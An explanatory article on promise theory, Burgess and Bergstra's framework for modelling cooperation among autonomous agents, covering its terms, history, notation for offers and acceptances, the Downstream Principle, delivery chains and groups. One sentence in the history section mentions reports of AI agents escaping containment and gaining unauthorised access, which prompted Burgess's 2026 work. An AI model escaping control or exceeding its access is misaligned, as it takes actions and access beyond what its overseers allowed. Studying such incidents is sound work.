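# Promise theory: cooperation among autonomous agents that promise only their own behaviour

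## What promise theory is and where it came from

Promise theory is a method for analysing systems whose parts cannot fully control one another. Mark Burgess, a physicist turned computer scientist, proposed it in 2004 for thinking about large networks of computers, and he later developed it with the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra. It describes a system as a collection of agents, each of which can make promises only about its own behaviour.

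Suppose a web shop's pages draw on a database that another company runs. The database company says it will send data within five milliseconds, and the shop's owner wants to tell customers that pages will go out within ten. *An Approach to Understanding Policy Based on Autonomy and Voluntary Cooperation* (Burgess, 2005) analyses a similar case with the same two figures and points out that the two statements guarantee little. They don't commit the web server to using the database's data, and neither the database nor the customer can make it do so. The shop's owner also can't make the database fast. If it slows down, the owner can complain, switch supplier or show yesterday's prices, but these are all changes to the owner's own behaviour.

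Promise theory turns that line into a rule, which Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, states as the fundamental tenet: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is a practical observation about what an agent can be said to control. Anyone can say "the database will answer in five milliseconds", but only the database's side can do anything to make that true.

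The tenet rests on autonomy, which here means that no outside party can fully determine what an agent does. Burgess requires only that some change of state happen inside a boundary, hidden from other agents, and he says explicitly that this implies neither free will nor intelligent thought. Cells, people and programs all qualify. In an early essay, *Promise You a Rose Garden* (2007), Burgess granted that computers cannot really promise anything, since the humans who program them supply the intentions. He talks as if machines decided for themselves because different people often separately make the decisions for different machines, and the result looks much the same from outside.

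Applying the idea of a promise to objects is less straightforward. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) suggests imagining an intelligent agent who promises on the object's behalf, which is awkward because the theory's first rule forbids promising on another's behalf. The paper leaves a definition that would fit every kind of promiser to future work. In practice, Bergstra and Burgess set the problem aside. An engineer can read the expected resistance from a resistor's coloured bands without deciding whether the resistor can think.

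An obvious objection is that people do control machines, since an administrator with the right password can make a server do almost anything. Burgess answers this in *Promises and Impositions*, the first chapter of his popular book *Thinking in Promises* (2015). He says a computer follows instructions only because somebody built it to, and it stops if somebody pulls out the input wires. He explains military command the same way, as a general willingness to follow orders that sometimes fails. This is consistent, but if every case of obedience counts as prior consent, no amount of obedience could count against the tenet. It seems better to treat the tenet as a modelling convention than as a discovery about the world, and Burgess comes close to saying so. He calls the position extreme and thinks it useful for that reason, because a modeller who starts there can add back any degree of compliance,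 provided that they write it down as a promise.

### The basic terms

Bergstra and Burgess repeatedly use the example of a cat that needs feeding while its owner is away. With slight extension, the example illustrates all the basic terms. The definitions below follow their book *Promise Theory* (2014, second edition 2019).

An *agent* is any part of a system that can change or act independently. The owner and the neighbour are agents, and the automatic feeder in the kitchen can be one too if it is useful to treat it that way. The modeller chooses the boundaries, so the couple next door might count as one agent, or as two if only one of them remembers to feed the cat.

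A *promise* is an agent's statement to others of what it intends about its own behaviour. "I'll feed your cat every evening" is a promise. So is "I fed your cat while you were away", because the owner has yet to check. Sincerity is not required, and a neighbour who never meant to turn up has still made a promise, a deceptive one. Nor does a promise settle what will happen: Burgess (2026), in *Quantitative Promise Theory*, describes it as neither a guarantee nor an obligation. To people who want a guarantee instead, Burgess replies in his *Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory* that a guarantee is only a further promise about what the giver will do if the first outcome fails, such as refund the money. (The "promises" of JavaScript, which stand in for a result that has not arrived yet, are a narrow programming device that fits the general notion but should not be confused with it.)

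*Acceptance* is also a promise, made by the owner to the neighbour. The owner accepts by promising to leave a key and to rely on the neighbour. The neighbour's offer does not create this promise. The owner can accept only part of the offer, such as feeding but not brushing, or none of it, in which case the neighbour cannot get in.

Now suppose the owner texts from the airport to ask the neighbour to water the plants too. The neighbour never agreed to take on extra jobs, so this is an *imposition*, an attempt to induce behaviour in an agent that has not promised to accept it. Impositions range from hints to commands. The neighbour may oblige, but may also have no watering can or not see the text until Sunday. Burgess compares an imposition to throwing someone a ball without arranging it first.

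An *obligation* is a requirement to act that usually comes from a rule or another party. Bergstra and Burgess class it as an imposition that carries a penalty for non-compliance. A law against cruelty to animals obliges the owner to get the cat fed, and the neighbour's promise helps the owner to comply. The promise is separate from the obligation, since the neighbour could have made it in a country with no such law. Many philosophers hold that a promise creates an obligation to keep it, but Bergstra and Burgess disagree and treat a promise as information that helps others form expectations.

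Finally, an *assessment* is one agent's own judgement of whether another kept its promise. The owner comes home to a thin-looking cat and concludes that the neighbour broke the promise. Somebody across the landing, who saw the neighbour go in with a tin every evening, concludes the opposite. Both may be honest, since they saw different things. Interpretations can differ too. Bergstra and Burgess remark that an owner might be annoyed to learn that the neighbour fed the cat at all, if the cat was on a diet. The theory has no referee to decide between these assessments. A court or a manager can play that part, but in the model they are also agents with their own assessments.

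### How the theory arose

In the early 2000s, researchers in network management were trying to run computers by policy, with an administrator writing rules for every machine to follow. But rules can conflict, even within a single folder. For example, one rule might make a directory writable while another makes a file inside it read-only. Unless someone has specified which rule wins, the outcome depends on the order in which the machine reads them. Such conflicts are worse across a network. In *An Introduction to Promise Theory*, a set of slides for network-management researchers, Burgess (2006) questioned the assumption that all the machines share one consistent set of rules. He argued that devices were about to move out of server rooms and into "walls and malls", where each would have several masters and would follow anybody's policy only voluntarily.

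Burgess came to promise theory as a practitioner, having written CFEngine, a program that keeps computers in the state their administrators want. According to the biography accompanying his talk *The Business of Configuration Management*, he has a doctorate in theoretical physics from Newcastle and worked at Oslo University College from 1994 to 2011. In an interview with Farrow, *promises, promises* (2007), he said he had been reading other people's attempts to capture policy in modal logic, the logic of what is necessary or permitted, and had decided that they were "a complete waste of time". Meanwhile he was working with two colleagues at the telecoms company Telenor on ranking methods like the one behind Google's search engine, and he wondered whether these could pinpoint trouble in a computer network. He came to think that a network succeeds or fails because of what its nodes do for each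 other. He thought single events were too fleeting to reveal much about this, so he wanted a way to describe how each component behaves towards the others on average.

The word "promise" proved useful because it distinguishes design errors from faults. A design error occurs when somebody relies on behaviour that a component never promised, and a fault occurs when the component promised the behaviour but could not deliver it. Without a record of promises, the two look alike. Farrow suggested to Burgess that nothing stops a system from promising what it cannot do. Burgess agreed, and mentioned a power supply he had recently bought whose current rating was false.

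Burgess usually dates the proposal to 2004, but his 2014 article for Linux Journal, *Promise Theory—What Is It?*, gives 2005, the year of the first paper. *Promise Theory as a Tool for Informaticians* (Bergstra, 2020) also uses 2005. As Burgess recalls, the first response was that promise theory was just service-oriented architecture, an existing style of building software out of separate services.

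The 2005 paper already includes the autonomy requirement that no agent can force another to accept information or change its behaviour. But unlike in the later books, Burgess assumed there that agents always keep their promises, and he put off the question of what happens when they do not. He called a promise "broken" when one agent made two different promises to the same recipient. By the 2007 essay, a promise had become a best effort without guarantees, although Burgess still used "broken" for contradictory promises. Most of the theory's current treatment of trust and checking depends on that change, since there would be little to check if agents always kept their promises.

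Bergstra appears in the acknowledgements of the 2005 paper, and Burgess's *Research interests* page dates their main work of formalising the theory from 2007. In their 2008 paper, they called the subject a branch of informal logic, still in its initial phase, and distinguished promises from predictions. A promiser has some influence on the outcome, unlike someone who forecasts rain. Bergstra and Burgess argue that the promiser's reputation backs the promise. They gave the theory its full treatment in their 2014 book, where they admit in the preface that they "found no satisfactory logic of promises" and would concentrate on applications. *Thinking in Promises* followed a year later for readers who did not want the mathematics.

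In 2026, Burgess returned to the theory's foundations because of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses what to do and calls on other software to do it. His April paper restates the principles of cooperation for people and machines together. A paper from May and June adds probability and information theory, since most earlier work had only classified what agents can and cannot do. In August he turned to legal responsibility, prompted by reports of AI agents escaping their containment and gaining unauthorised access. In a postscript to that paper, he concedes that the theory had "limited impact" in its first twenty years, until AI agents revived interest.

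That admission can be true even though the *Frequently Asked Questions* describes thousands of companies as users of CFEngine. CFEngine dates from 1993, a decade before promise theory, and an administrator can run it without having heard of the theory. Its popularity is decent evidence that machines can maintain themselves on a large scale, but much weaker evidence for the theory. Burgess wrote all the main texts, alone or with Bergstra, so the accounts of the theory's successes are largely their own.

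### What kind of theory it is

In his popular book, Burgess asks whether promise theory is really a theory. He says it solves no specific problem but supplies a language for describing how agents cooperate when each has only part of the information. It is comparable to double-entry bookkeeping, which can't show whether a firm will survive but makes certain gaps hard to miss once the figures are entered.

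The 2007 essay gives an example of such a hole. To turn the name of a site into a numerical address, a web browser asks a small local program, the resolver, which is supposed to ask a name server elsewhere. Suppose that the server promises to answer requests and the resolver promises to answer the browser. Burgess noticed that the resolver could keep its promise by replying "I don't know" every time, because it never promised to pass the question on or to use the server's reply. Adding those two promises closes the hole. He accepts that engineers could have found the hole without him, but argues that they can find it from a sketch, before they know anything about the particular software.

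All of this follows from the list of promises, without any experiment, so it doesn't show how often real resolvers fail. To find that out, someone has to identify the agents and their promises, then measure how reliably the agents keep them.

Burgess sometimes claims more for the theory. In the *Frequently Asked Questions* he responds to the charge that it is "not even wrong", a physicist's insult for ideas too vague to test, by listing some predictions. One is that systems work only where there is both offer and acceptance, so commands fail without a prior invitation. This is close to true by the theory's own definitions, because a command that reliably works shows that the receiver had, in effect, agreed to take commands. Another is that an imposition has at best an even chance of being honoured in time, while a promise can be certain to be. He offers no data for the figure, and it is hard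 to see how to test it. If a server obeys its administrator 99 times in 100, the modeller can reclassify its obedience as a promise instead of counting it as a counterexample.

In their opening chapter, Bergstra and Burgess warn readers not to take the theory for a manifesto against central control, as some have. Starting from autonomous agents lets them work out how well centralised and decentralised arrangements do in given circumstances, and they expect no simple prescription to fit every case. Promises can express even a strict hierarchy: each subordinate promises to follow the orders of the one above, and the model can also record what happens when a subordinate doesn't.

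## Writing a system down as offers and acceptances

To model a system with promise theory, an analyst writes down who promises what to whom, and then checks whether the list is enough to produce the result that somebody wants. The steps below draw on *Promise Theory*. The short procedure in its opening chapter includes finding the agents, establishing their promises and removing conflicts, while the steps on acceptance and conditions come from rules in later chapters:

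1. List the agents. A part of the system counts as independent if it has different information from its neighbours or sees things from a different position.
2. For each agent, list what it can promise about its own behaviour.
3. Pair every offer with an acceptance by the agent that is supposed to receive it.
4. Add the conditions on which promises depend.
5. Look for gaps and conflicts.

A requirement such as "pages must load in ten milliseconds" belongs on the list only after somebody has turned it into promises by agents that can affect load times. Bergstra and Burgess consider the list complete when an onlooker who knew all the promises could describe the whole group as one agent making one promise. No agent inside the system has this view, and Bergstra and Burgess adopt it only for the modeller's convenience. They also advise modellers to plan for promises that fail, since even a machine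 can break down.

### Offer, acceptance and overlap

In the notation, S is the source of an offer and R is the receiver. A basic exchange takes two lines:

- S —(+b)→ R: S promises R to provide b.
- R —(−b)→ S: R promises S to take b.

The arrow runs from the agent that makes the promise to the agent that receives it, so R's arrow points against the flow of whatever S provides. The letter b stands for the body of the promise, which has a type (the kind of thing promised) and a constraint (how much, or within what limits). If somebody promises to travel to work on Mondays and Fridays, the type is travelling to work and the constraint is Mondays and Fridays.

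R may want less than S offers, so each promise needs its own body. Only the overlap of the two bodies, written b<sub>S</sub> ∩ b<sub>R</sub>, can pass between the agents. Suppose a service offers to answer up to 100 requests a second and a client promises to use up to 60. The offer covers rates from 0 to 100 and the acceptance covers rates from 0 to 60, so at most 60 requests a second can pass. If the client needed at least 120 a second, the overlap would be empty and nothing would pass, even though neither agent had broken a promise.

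The overlap is an upper limit derived from the promises, not from measurement. The actual rate might be 45 because the client has little to do this morning, or zero because the service has crashed.

Now suppose that the service counts each record it looks up as one request, while the client asks for records in batches of five and counts each batch as one request. When the client uses its full 60 requests a second, it is asking for 300 records, but the service offered only 100, which is 20 batches. The client gets a third of what it was due by its own count, while by the service's count the promise is kept and the client is asking for three times what was offered. The overlap appeared to be 60, but in the client's units it was only 20. Comparing the two numbers would not have revealed this, because the mismatch was in the types. One remedy is to add another pair of promises, in which the service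 states that one record counts as one request and the client accepts this definition.

An unannounced request is an imposition, which is a small problem for a method meant to work with promises. Bergstra and Burgess deal with this by having the service promise to accept requests. They also show that the modeller can often replace the imposition with two promises, one by the service to offer something and one by the client to use it. But they warn that asking for something is not the same as accepting it. A model that records only requests would not show that a program's own firewall blocks the data it requested, or that an invited foreign guest has no visa.

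### Conditions, and who knows about them

The web shop that depends on another company's database, with its two figures of five and ten milliseconds, needs a promise with a condition attached. A vertical bar stands for "if":

- database → web server: +data within 5 ms
- web server → database: −data within 5 ms
- web server → customer: +page within 10 ms | data within 5 ms
- web server → customer: −data within 5 ms

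For Bergstra and Burgess, the conditional offer of a page is not yet, on its own, a promise that anybody can assess, because the customer can't tell whether the condition will ever hold. A web server that had never been connected to a database could make the same statement. They call the extreme case, "I'll do it if I can", an evasion. In the last line, the web server tells the customer that it has arranged to take the data and use it, which makes the condition credible.

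With all four lines in place, the customer can treat the conditional offer almost like an ordinary one. The two would be equivalent if the web server held the data itself and promised that too. When the data comes from somebody else, the customer has only the web server's assurance about it, and may reasonably be less confident in the result.

Conditions can also bring a system to a halt. If a shop promises to ship goods once it has the money, and a customer promises to pay once the goods arrive, their promises are consistent, but both will wait forever unless one of them drops the condition and goes first. Bergstra and Burgess compare this to a car engine at rest. Burning fuel would keep the engine turning, and a turning engine would keep drawing in fuel, but neither process begins until the starter motor turns the engine.

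A promise can only affect the plans of agents that have received information about it. These agents make up its *scope*. By default the scope includes only the promiser and the recipient, but the modeller can write a wider one under the arrow. Suppose the service in the earlier example lowers its offer from 100 requests a second to 40. A colleague who knows only about the client's acceptance will still expect 60 to pass, while someone who knows about both promises will expect 40. They may argue about who is right because they have been told different things.

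### A gap in a bank

*Program Promises* (Aredo, Burgess and Hagen, 2007) puts these pieces together in a banking example. It starts with a design in the Unified Modelling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for planning software. The bank lets anybody pay cash into any account, and lets its employees make certain privileged changes to accounts. The diagram divides a general class of persons into customers and employees. This treats customers and employees as different people, although bank staff may well have accounts at their own bank. It also allows employees to make privileged changes to their own accounts, which gives them an opportunity to embezzle.

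In the promise version, the agents are persons and accounts. Each person promises a name, and may also promise to be acting as a customer or as an employee. An obvious next step is to have persons promise to make privileged changes only when they are employees. Aredo and colleagues considered this and dropped it, because a dishonest person could simply leave out the condition. They attached the conditions to what the account accepts instead:

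- It accepts ordinary use if the person's name matches the owner's and the person is not acting as an employee.
- It accepts privileged changes if the person is acting as an employee and the name does not match the owner's.
- It accepts cash from anyone.

A bank clerk can still use their own account, but must leave employee mode to do it. The conditions for ordinary use and for privileged changes can never hold at the same time.

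UML is not solely to blame for these problems. Aredo and colleagues say that reorganising the diagram would have avoided both, and a modeller who used promises could also have forgotten to exclude the owner. The advantage of the promise method is that every offer needs an acceptance, so the modeller has to decide what an account will accept, from whom and on what condition. Even in the repaired model, an employee could pass the test by giving a colleague's name, because the account compares its owner's name with whatever name the person promises. Preventing this requires a further promise about proof of identity.

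### Promises that clash

The theory allows an agent to make two promises that it cannot both keep, such as promising to attend a meeting in Oslo and another in Amsterdam at the same time. Bergstra and Burgess call such promises incompatible and mark them with the sign #.

Bergstra, Bethke and Burgess (2007), in *A process algebra based framework for promise theory*, used process algebra, a notation for recording which events can follow which, to try to make the search for such clashes more systematic. They allow four promises about any service: to provide it, to use it, not to provide it and not to use it. A task is always incompatible with its negation, and two tasks can clash only if they are of the same type. The state of a system is a set of promises with no clashes, and an agent may add a promise only if the set remains free of clashes.

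Some tasks are acceptable on their own but can't be done with two partners at once. Bergstra and colleagues call these exclusive, and illustrate them with a trip of their own. Jan promises Mark a lift to Jacobs University in Bremen, and Mark accepts. Then Jürgen also offers Mark a lift. Mark can't ride in two cars, so he promises not to use Jürgen's offer. Jürgen withdraws the offer, Mark withdraws his refusal, and only the arrangement with Jan remains. The same sequence describes a user choosing between two internet providers. The algebra covers only the making and withdrawing of promises, so the sequence is valid even if Jan doesn't give Mark the lift.

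This kind of check also requires someone to list which tasks clash. In *Promise Theory*, Bergstra and Burgess concede that there is no general way to know this and that each agent must judge for itself. Scope can also hide a clash. They imagine someone who promises one person "I love you" and promises Mary that this is not so. If neither listener hears what the other was told, only the promiser can notice the contradiction.

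When two users want something that only one can have, the provider has a couple of standard remedies. It can promise X unless somebody has already taken Y, and Y unless somebody has already taken X, so that the first user's choice settles the matter. Programmers do the same when they lock a file while one program writes to it. The provider can also add capacity, as a supermarket does by opening another checkout. A receiver also needs a rule for choosing between answers when two suppliers answer the same question differently. Bergstra and Burgess regard the lack of such a rule as a sign that the receiver's promise was incomplete.

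Over-promising is easier to detect because it only takes counting. An agent over-promises when it has room for n recipients but makes the promise to more than n. Burgess gives the example of 100 seats promised to 150 passengers. This does no harm if at most 100 of them accept. If 90 accept, the seats are 90 per cent full. If all 150 accept, demand is one and a half times supply, and 50 people have to wait.

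Burgess says time-sharing can resolve such a promise. This would work for another of the theory's examples, a car park with 10 spaces for 20 employees, if the employees came in shifts. But it won't work for a passenger who was promised a seat on this morning's flight and gets one tomorrow. Whether waiting counts as keeping the promise depends on whether the promise's body includes a time, and a modeller who writes just "a seat" will miss the problem.

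The number of places and the amount per place also need separate figures. *Promise Theory* gives the example of a network switch that offers 48 connections of ten gigabits each. A client takes one and promises to use only one gigabit. That leaves 47 connections for others, even though the client uses only a tenth of its connection's capacity.

### The Downstream Principle

In every example so far, the receiver's acceptance has been as necessary as the offer. S can't promise acceptance on R's behalf, so R can turn the offer down, take part of it, or use it in a way S never intended. Burgess concludes that agents on the receiving end "have the ultimate power of decision over the outcome", and calls this the Downstream Principle. Influence flows from the provider, who is upstream, to the receiver, who is downstream.

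This derivation seems to prove too little. S can also decline to make an offer, or make one and not deliver, and then R gets nothing however willing it was to accept. Since both promises are needed, each side has a veto, but that doesn't give either side the last word. Bergstra and Burgess add in *Promise Theory* that the agent furthest downstream has the best opportunity to correct or absorb a fault. This is often true. A shop that receives a late delivery can sell from stock or ring another wholesaler, while the factory may not even know that anything is wrong. But this depends on the shop's position and resources, and it would be false of a shop with no stock and no other wholesaler.

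Burgess then concludes that when a provider fails to keep a promise, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame", since it could have found several providers or planned for the failure. He adds that it doesn't help to blame a newspaper for bad news or a chatbot for a bad answer. *Promise Theory* gives a corresponding example, in which a doctor promises a patient that some pills will cure them. If the patient doesn't take the pills, the patient is responsible for the cure. Most people would agree, because the patient never took what the doctor offered. But the example gives no reason why the patient should also be responsible if they take every pill and stay ill.

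The difficulty is greater when there is only one supplier. Suppose a village gets all its water from one company, and the taps run dry. The company has broken a promise the villagers relied on, and they could not have signed up with a second company because there isn't one. Bergstra and Burgess themselves ask what happens if no alternative is available.

The reply, which Burgess repeats in 2026, is that a receiver has causal responsibility only when it is free to get the promised service elsewhere. A receiver with several providers has that freedom and so bears responsibility, but the villagers have no alternative and so do not. Burgess says that an agent with no choice but to rely on an upstream promise has effectively promised away its own independence.

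This answers the objection by giving up part of the original claim, which seems right. But Burgess doesn't fully keep to this concession. In the same passage he says that a client is always responsible for its use of a service, because nobody forced it. Later in the paper he grants that obvious alternatives may be missing, and says that agents then choose to accept the risk. It is implausible that villagers choose to accept the risk of needing water. And if the absence of force is enough to make them responsible, it is hard to see why the definition should include the freedom to go elsewhere.

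Bergstra and Burgess give a better version in *Promise Theory*, where the promiser is responsible for keeping the promise and the final recipient is responsible for securing the outcome. The water company is therefore responsible for the dry taps, while a villager who could easily have stored a few bottles is responsible for having nothing to drink that morning. Neither responsibility cancels the other. Bergstra and Burgess leave the separate question of who deserves blame to social norms and the law.

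In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess also states the principle more modestly, as the causal claim that the result depends on what the downstream agent selects. A single supplier is not a counterexample to this version, because the receiver can still accept or refuse the offer, but the principle is much less informative when refusing means going without water.

A modeller can apply this by noting beside each acceptance how many other agents offer the same thing. If there are none, the receiver can't protect itself by switching, and has to keep a reserve, do the job itself or live with the risk. Even a second supplier may not protect it, because both suppliers may depend on the same third company and fail together. The receiver often can't see that far up a chain of intermediaries.

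### Shared vocabulary

An offer and an acceptance can match word for word and still fail because the words mean different things to the two agents. In *Promise Theory*, an airline promises power on board a flight from London to New York. A British passenger takes this to mean she can charge her phone, but finds sockets for American plugs. The airline did provide power, but its promise didn't specify the type of socket.

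Burgess describes the problem using three languages: the sender's, the receiver's and the one they use between them. The shared language can be small or large, and each has its drawbacks. A fast-food restaurant has a short menu, so a customer can order in two words and the kitchen knows exactly what to make, but the customer can't ask for eggs cooked a particular way, as they could in a diner. Engineers also choose small vocabularies for signals between machines, largely because they allow short, precise messages. But a small vocabulary is precise only if both sides have learned the same version, and repeating a word doesn't help a receiver who never learned its meaning.

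A large vocabulary lets the sender rephrase a message. This can clear up a misunderstanding, but every additional sentence may contradict an earlier one. Burgess points out that the agents can't tell when they have said enough unless they check with each other what each has understood.

Translation between vocabularies may work in one direction only. Burgess gives an example with two small sets of commands. One has five words: SEND, RECEIVE, SEEK, FORWARD and BACK. The other has three: PUT, GET and APPEND. PUT means the same as SEND, and GET the same as RECEIVE. APPEND, which adds something at the end, takes three of the five words: SEEK, FORWARD and SEND. He writes the translation as a matrix, in which a 1 means that the command in that row uses the word in that column:

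| | SEND | RECEIVE | SEEK | FORWARD | BACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GET | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| APPEND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every command in the three-word language can be translated into the five-word one, but the reverse is impossible because the matrix has no inverse. BACK does not occur in any row, so the smaller language cannot express it, and SEEK occurs only as part of APPEND. The matrix also leaves out word order. A program that sends its data before looking for the end of the file will put the data in the wrong place, although its row in the table would be identical. Burgess does bring in word order when he discusses richer languages, so the matrix is best taken as an illustration of one-way translation, not as a usable translator.

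He also suggests testing whether a translation is faithful by translating a promise into the other agent's language and back, then checking whether it is still the same promise. This test would have caught the disagreement about requests. The service offers 100 requests a second. The client restates the offer as 100 batches of five records. The service translates that back as 500 requests, so both sides learn of the problem before any traffic flows.

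Burgess doubts that independent agents will often pass this test perfectly. He advises them to expect some misunderstanding and to make extra promises to allow for it. He also applies this to AI agents, since two agents running on the same large language model may still understand a word differently if each works from its own context.

Extra promises about meaning also have to be expressed in some language, so agents can't build a shared vocabulary from nothing. Bergstra and Burgess accept that agents may need at least a basic common language before they can cooperate. For example, the service and the client can define a request as one record, but only if they already agree on what a record is.

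## Delegating work and forming groups without a controller

An online bookshop promises the customer a book but usually relies on a courier to deliver it, and the shop can't promise anything on the courier's behalf. Burgess works out which promises the shop, courier and customer need to make so that the customer can rely on the delivery. He calls the shop the server, thericourier the proxy and the customer the client. A proxy, or intermediary, is an agent that passes on or delivers what another agent promised.

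### One courier, eight promises

Burgess writes E for the result, which is that the customer has the package, and P for the courier's job of delivering it. The full arrangement has eight promises:

| Promise | In words | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| shop → customer: +E(P) | You will have the book, with a courier's help | The customer has no promise of a book from anyone who sells books |
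| customer → shop: −E(P) | I will take the book on those terms | The shop may send a book that nobody wants |
| shop → courier: +E | I will hand you the book | The courier may arrive and find nothing to collect |
| courier → shop: −E | I will take it from you | The parcel stays on the shop's counter |
| courier → shop: +P | I will deliver it to the customer | The shop has no basis for promising delivery |
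| shop → courier: −P | I will use your delivery service | The courier may keep space in the van for a shop that uses another firm |
| courier → customer: +P(E) | I will bring you the book once I have it | The customer doesn't know whom to expect at the door |
| customer → courier: −P(E) | I will accept it from you | The courier finds nobody in and takes the parcel away |

Some of these gaps stop the delivery, while others only make it less certain. If the courier won't take the parcel, the book doesn't arrive. If the shop never said it would use the courier, the book may still arrive, but the courier has to guess whether to keep space for it.

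E(P) is shorthand for two statements by the shop. The shop promises the book on condition that a courier delivers it, and it also tells the customer that it is using a courier, just as the web server had to tell its customer about the database. P(E) is likewise shorthand for two statements by the courier. With both written out in full, the eight promises become ten.

*Promise Theory* compares this arrangement with a simpler one called "fire and forget". The shop pushes a parcel at the courier, who pushes it at the customer, and each receiver promises only to take what comes. This needs only two impositions and two acceptances, and it works when nothing goes wrong. But if the parcel falls off the van, the shop has already done its part and may never hear about the loss, so somebody has to notice and start the delivery again.

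Under the eight promises, the shop promises a state of affairs (the customer has the book) instead of a single action (sending it). If a parcel goes missing, that promise is still unkept, so the shop has a reason to send another. Burgess adds the rule that no promise should lapse merely because an agent has failed to keep one. His claim that delivery is then assured is too strong, because no promise in the theory is a guarantee, and a bankrupt courier may be unable to deliver. The eight promises do record what each party intended, which helps anyone who later has to find out where a delivery failed.

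### Longer chains

Now suppose the book passes through three carriers. Burgess lists ten offers for this case, each paired with its acceptance, for a total of 20 promises. Each agent promises to hand the book to the next. Each carrier promises the agent before it that delivery will follow, and also makes a promise directly to the customer. Burgess concludes that the number of promises needed for fully promised delivery grows with the square of the number of intermediaries.

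The number of promises in his list grows more slowly than that, by six for each extra carrier, so N carriers need 6N + 2. *Promise Theory* gives the total as 4N(N + 1), which is correct for one carrier but comes to 48 for three, where the book's own list has the same 20 promises.

The content of the promises does grow with the square of the number of carriers. The shop's offer to the customer depends on the first carrier, whose delivery depends on the second, whose delivery depends on the third. Burgess writes this as S(P<sub>1</sub>(P<sub>2</sub>(P<sub>3</sub>))), which puts four labels into one promise. A longer chain has more promises, and on average each one has more labels. The ten offers for three carriers contain 28 labels, and the general formula for N carriers is (N + 1)(2N + 1). The number of labels is arguably a better measure of the work involved than the number of promises, because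 checking a promise also requires checking whatever it depends on.

The number of promises also grows with the square of the number of agents if the agents hardly trust each other. In that case, Burgess says, every agent has to promise every other that it will play its part. With N carriers, a shop and a customer, there are N + 2 agents, and each makes N + 1 promises, for a total of (N + 2)(N + 1). This total counts a promise from the shop to a carrier and one from the carrier to the shop separately.

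| Carriers | Promises in the chain | Labels in the chain's offers | Directed pairs if every agent promises every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| 10 | 62 | 231 | 132 |

The number 20 appears twice in the row for three carriers by coincidence. The chain's 20 promises cover only 14 of the 20 directed pairs, because each agent in the chain makes two promises to each of its neighbours. There are no promises between the shop and the second or third carrier, or between the first and third carriers. With ten carriers, the chain leaves 90 of the 132 directed pairs without a promise.

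### What the shop cannot see

These missing links matter when someone passes on a promise inaccurately. Suppose the second carrier tells the first that delivery will take five days, but the first tells the shop three. The shop has no contact with the second carrier, so it promises the customer three days. When the book arrives on the fifth day, the shop has broken a promise it made in good faith, even though the second carrier kept its own.

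Burgess points out that the server can't detect this kind of distortion. The customer might, because every carrier in Burgess's pattern also makes a promise to the customer. The customer could hear "three days" from the shop and "five days" from the second carrier, but the shop will find out only if the customer mentions it.

Burgess proposes that each carrier also make its promise directly to the shop, and that the shop's promise to the customer depend on those promises too. This would expose a carrier that altered someone else's promise, but not one that told everyone the same falsehood about its own.

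The same problem arises whenever information passes through an intermediary. Bergstra and Burgess note that the intermediary can pass on what it received or substitute its own version, and that the agent at the far end can't tell which it did. The intermediary can promise both sides that the two versions match, but they still have to trust that promise or compare what was sent with what arrived. Comparison is harder on an assembly line, because each agent is supposed to change what it receives. Burgess accepts that people often choose to trust the chain because checking it would take too much effort.

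### Agreements, and who goes first

A promise is one-sided, so the shop's promise of a book doesn't commit the customer to paying. For that, they need an agreement with promises in both directions. *Promise Theory* defines a contract as a bundle of promise proposals, which are promises that the parties have written down but not yet made. The contract comes into force when all the parties promise to accept the whole bundle, usually by signing it. An insurance company may not need to sign, because writing the contract on its letterhead can count as a signature. The bundle can also include promises about what each party will do if another breaks a promise.

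Signing doesn't settle who acts first. Burgess sets out a paid service as four promises:

- provider → customer: +service | payment
- customer → provider: −service
- customer → provider: +payment | service
- provider → customer: −payment

Even if both parties have signed, they are deadlocked like the shop and customer, each waiting for the other. Whoever breaks the deadlock by acting unconditionally risks the other keeping the service or the money and giving nothing back.

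Buying milk involves the same deadlock, though few people notice it. In Bergstra and Burgess's example, a shop promises to be open from seven to eleven and to take cash or cards. A customer comes in at half past ten and asks for milk. The request is an imposition, since the customer hadn't ordered any, but the shop has prepared for it. Bergstra and Burgess say that the request breaks the deadlock. It explains how the two come to meet at the counter, but one of them still has to hand over the milk or the money first. It hardly matters who does, because the sum is small and neither could get far after cheating the other.

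Whoever goes first in a repeated exchange continues to bear a risk, although Bergstra and Burgess also say that in the long run the order doesn't matter. They reason correctly that service-money-service-money and money-service-money-service soon look alike, but an employee paid at the end of each month is always lending the employer up to a month's work. Even after 20 years, the employee still loses if the employer goes bankrupt the day before payday. The parties can reduce this risk by exchanging smaller amounts more often, and the prospect of further trade gives both of them a reason not to cheat.

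### Groups that act as one agent

A customer who doesn't care how books travel can treat the shop and its carriers as a single agent. *Promise Theory* calls such a group a superagent if its members together keep a promise that none of them keeps alone. In a radio, for example, the resistors promise resistance and the capacitors promise to store charge, but no component promises music. The same components loose in a box would make the same individual promises but play nothing, because they would lack the promises that connect them. A modeller who breaks the radio down into parts therefore has to record those connections and the radio's own promise of music, as well as each part's promises.

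Bergstra and Burgess treat a superagent's promise as conditional on its members' promises to do their part. This resolves an apparent conflict with the rule that agents can promise only their own behaviour, since somebody usually has to speak for the group. In their example, a troop commander promises that the troop will surround a house. The commander can't do this alone, and is only guessing that the troop will do it unless its members have promised to do their part.

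They apply similar reasoning to hiring. A manager can impose tasks on people without knowing whether they are able or willing to do them. Alternatively, the manager can ask what each person can promise, choose among the offers, and then promise the company a project that depends on them.

Burgess (2015) says in *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)* that a promise involving other agents has complete information only if all the agents it mentions know about it. His example of an incomplete promise is one to follow somebody who hasn't heard about it. A project proposal would be incomplete in the same way if it named a contractor whom nobody had told about it.

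Within a group, an agent's role depends on the promises it makes and receives. *Promise Theory* describes three kinds:

- **Association:** agents make the same promise without any other connection, like all the machines in the world that promise to supply web pages.
- **Appointment:** other agents make the same promise to an agent, as fans do to a pop star who may never have heard of them.
- **Cooperation:** agents promise each other to coordinate, so that they can make a joint promise to somebody else. This takes a promise between every pair, in both directions.

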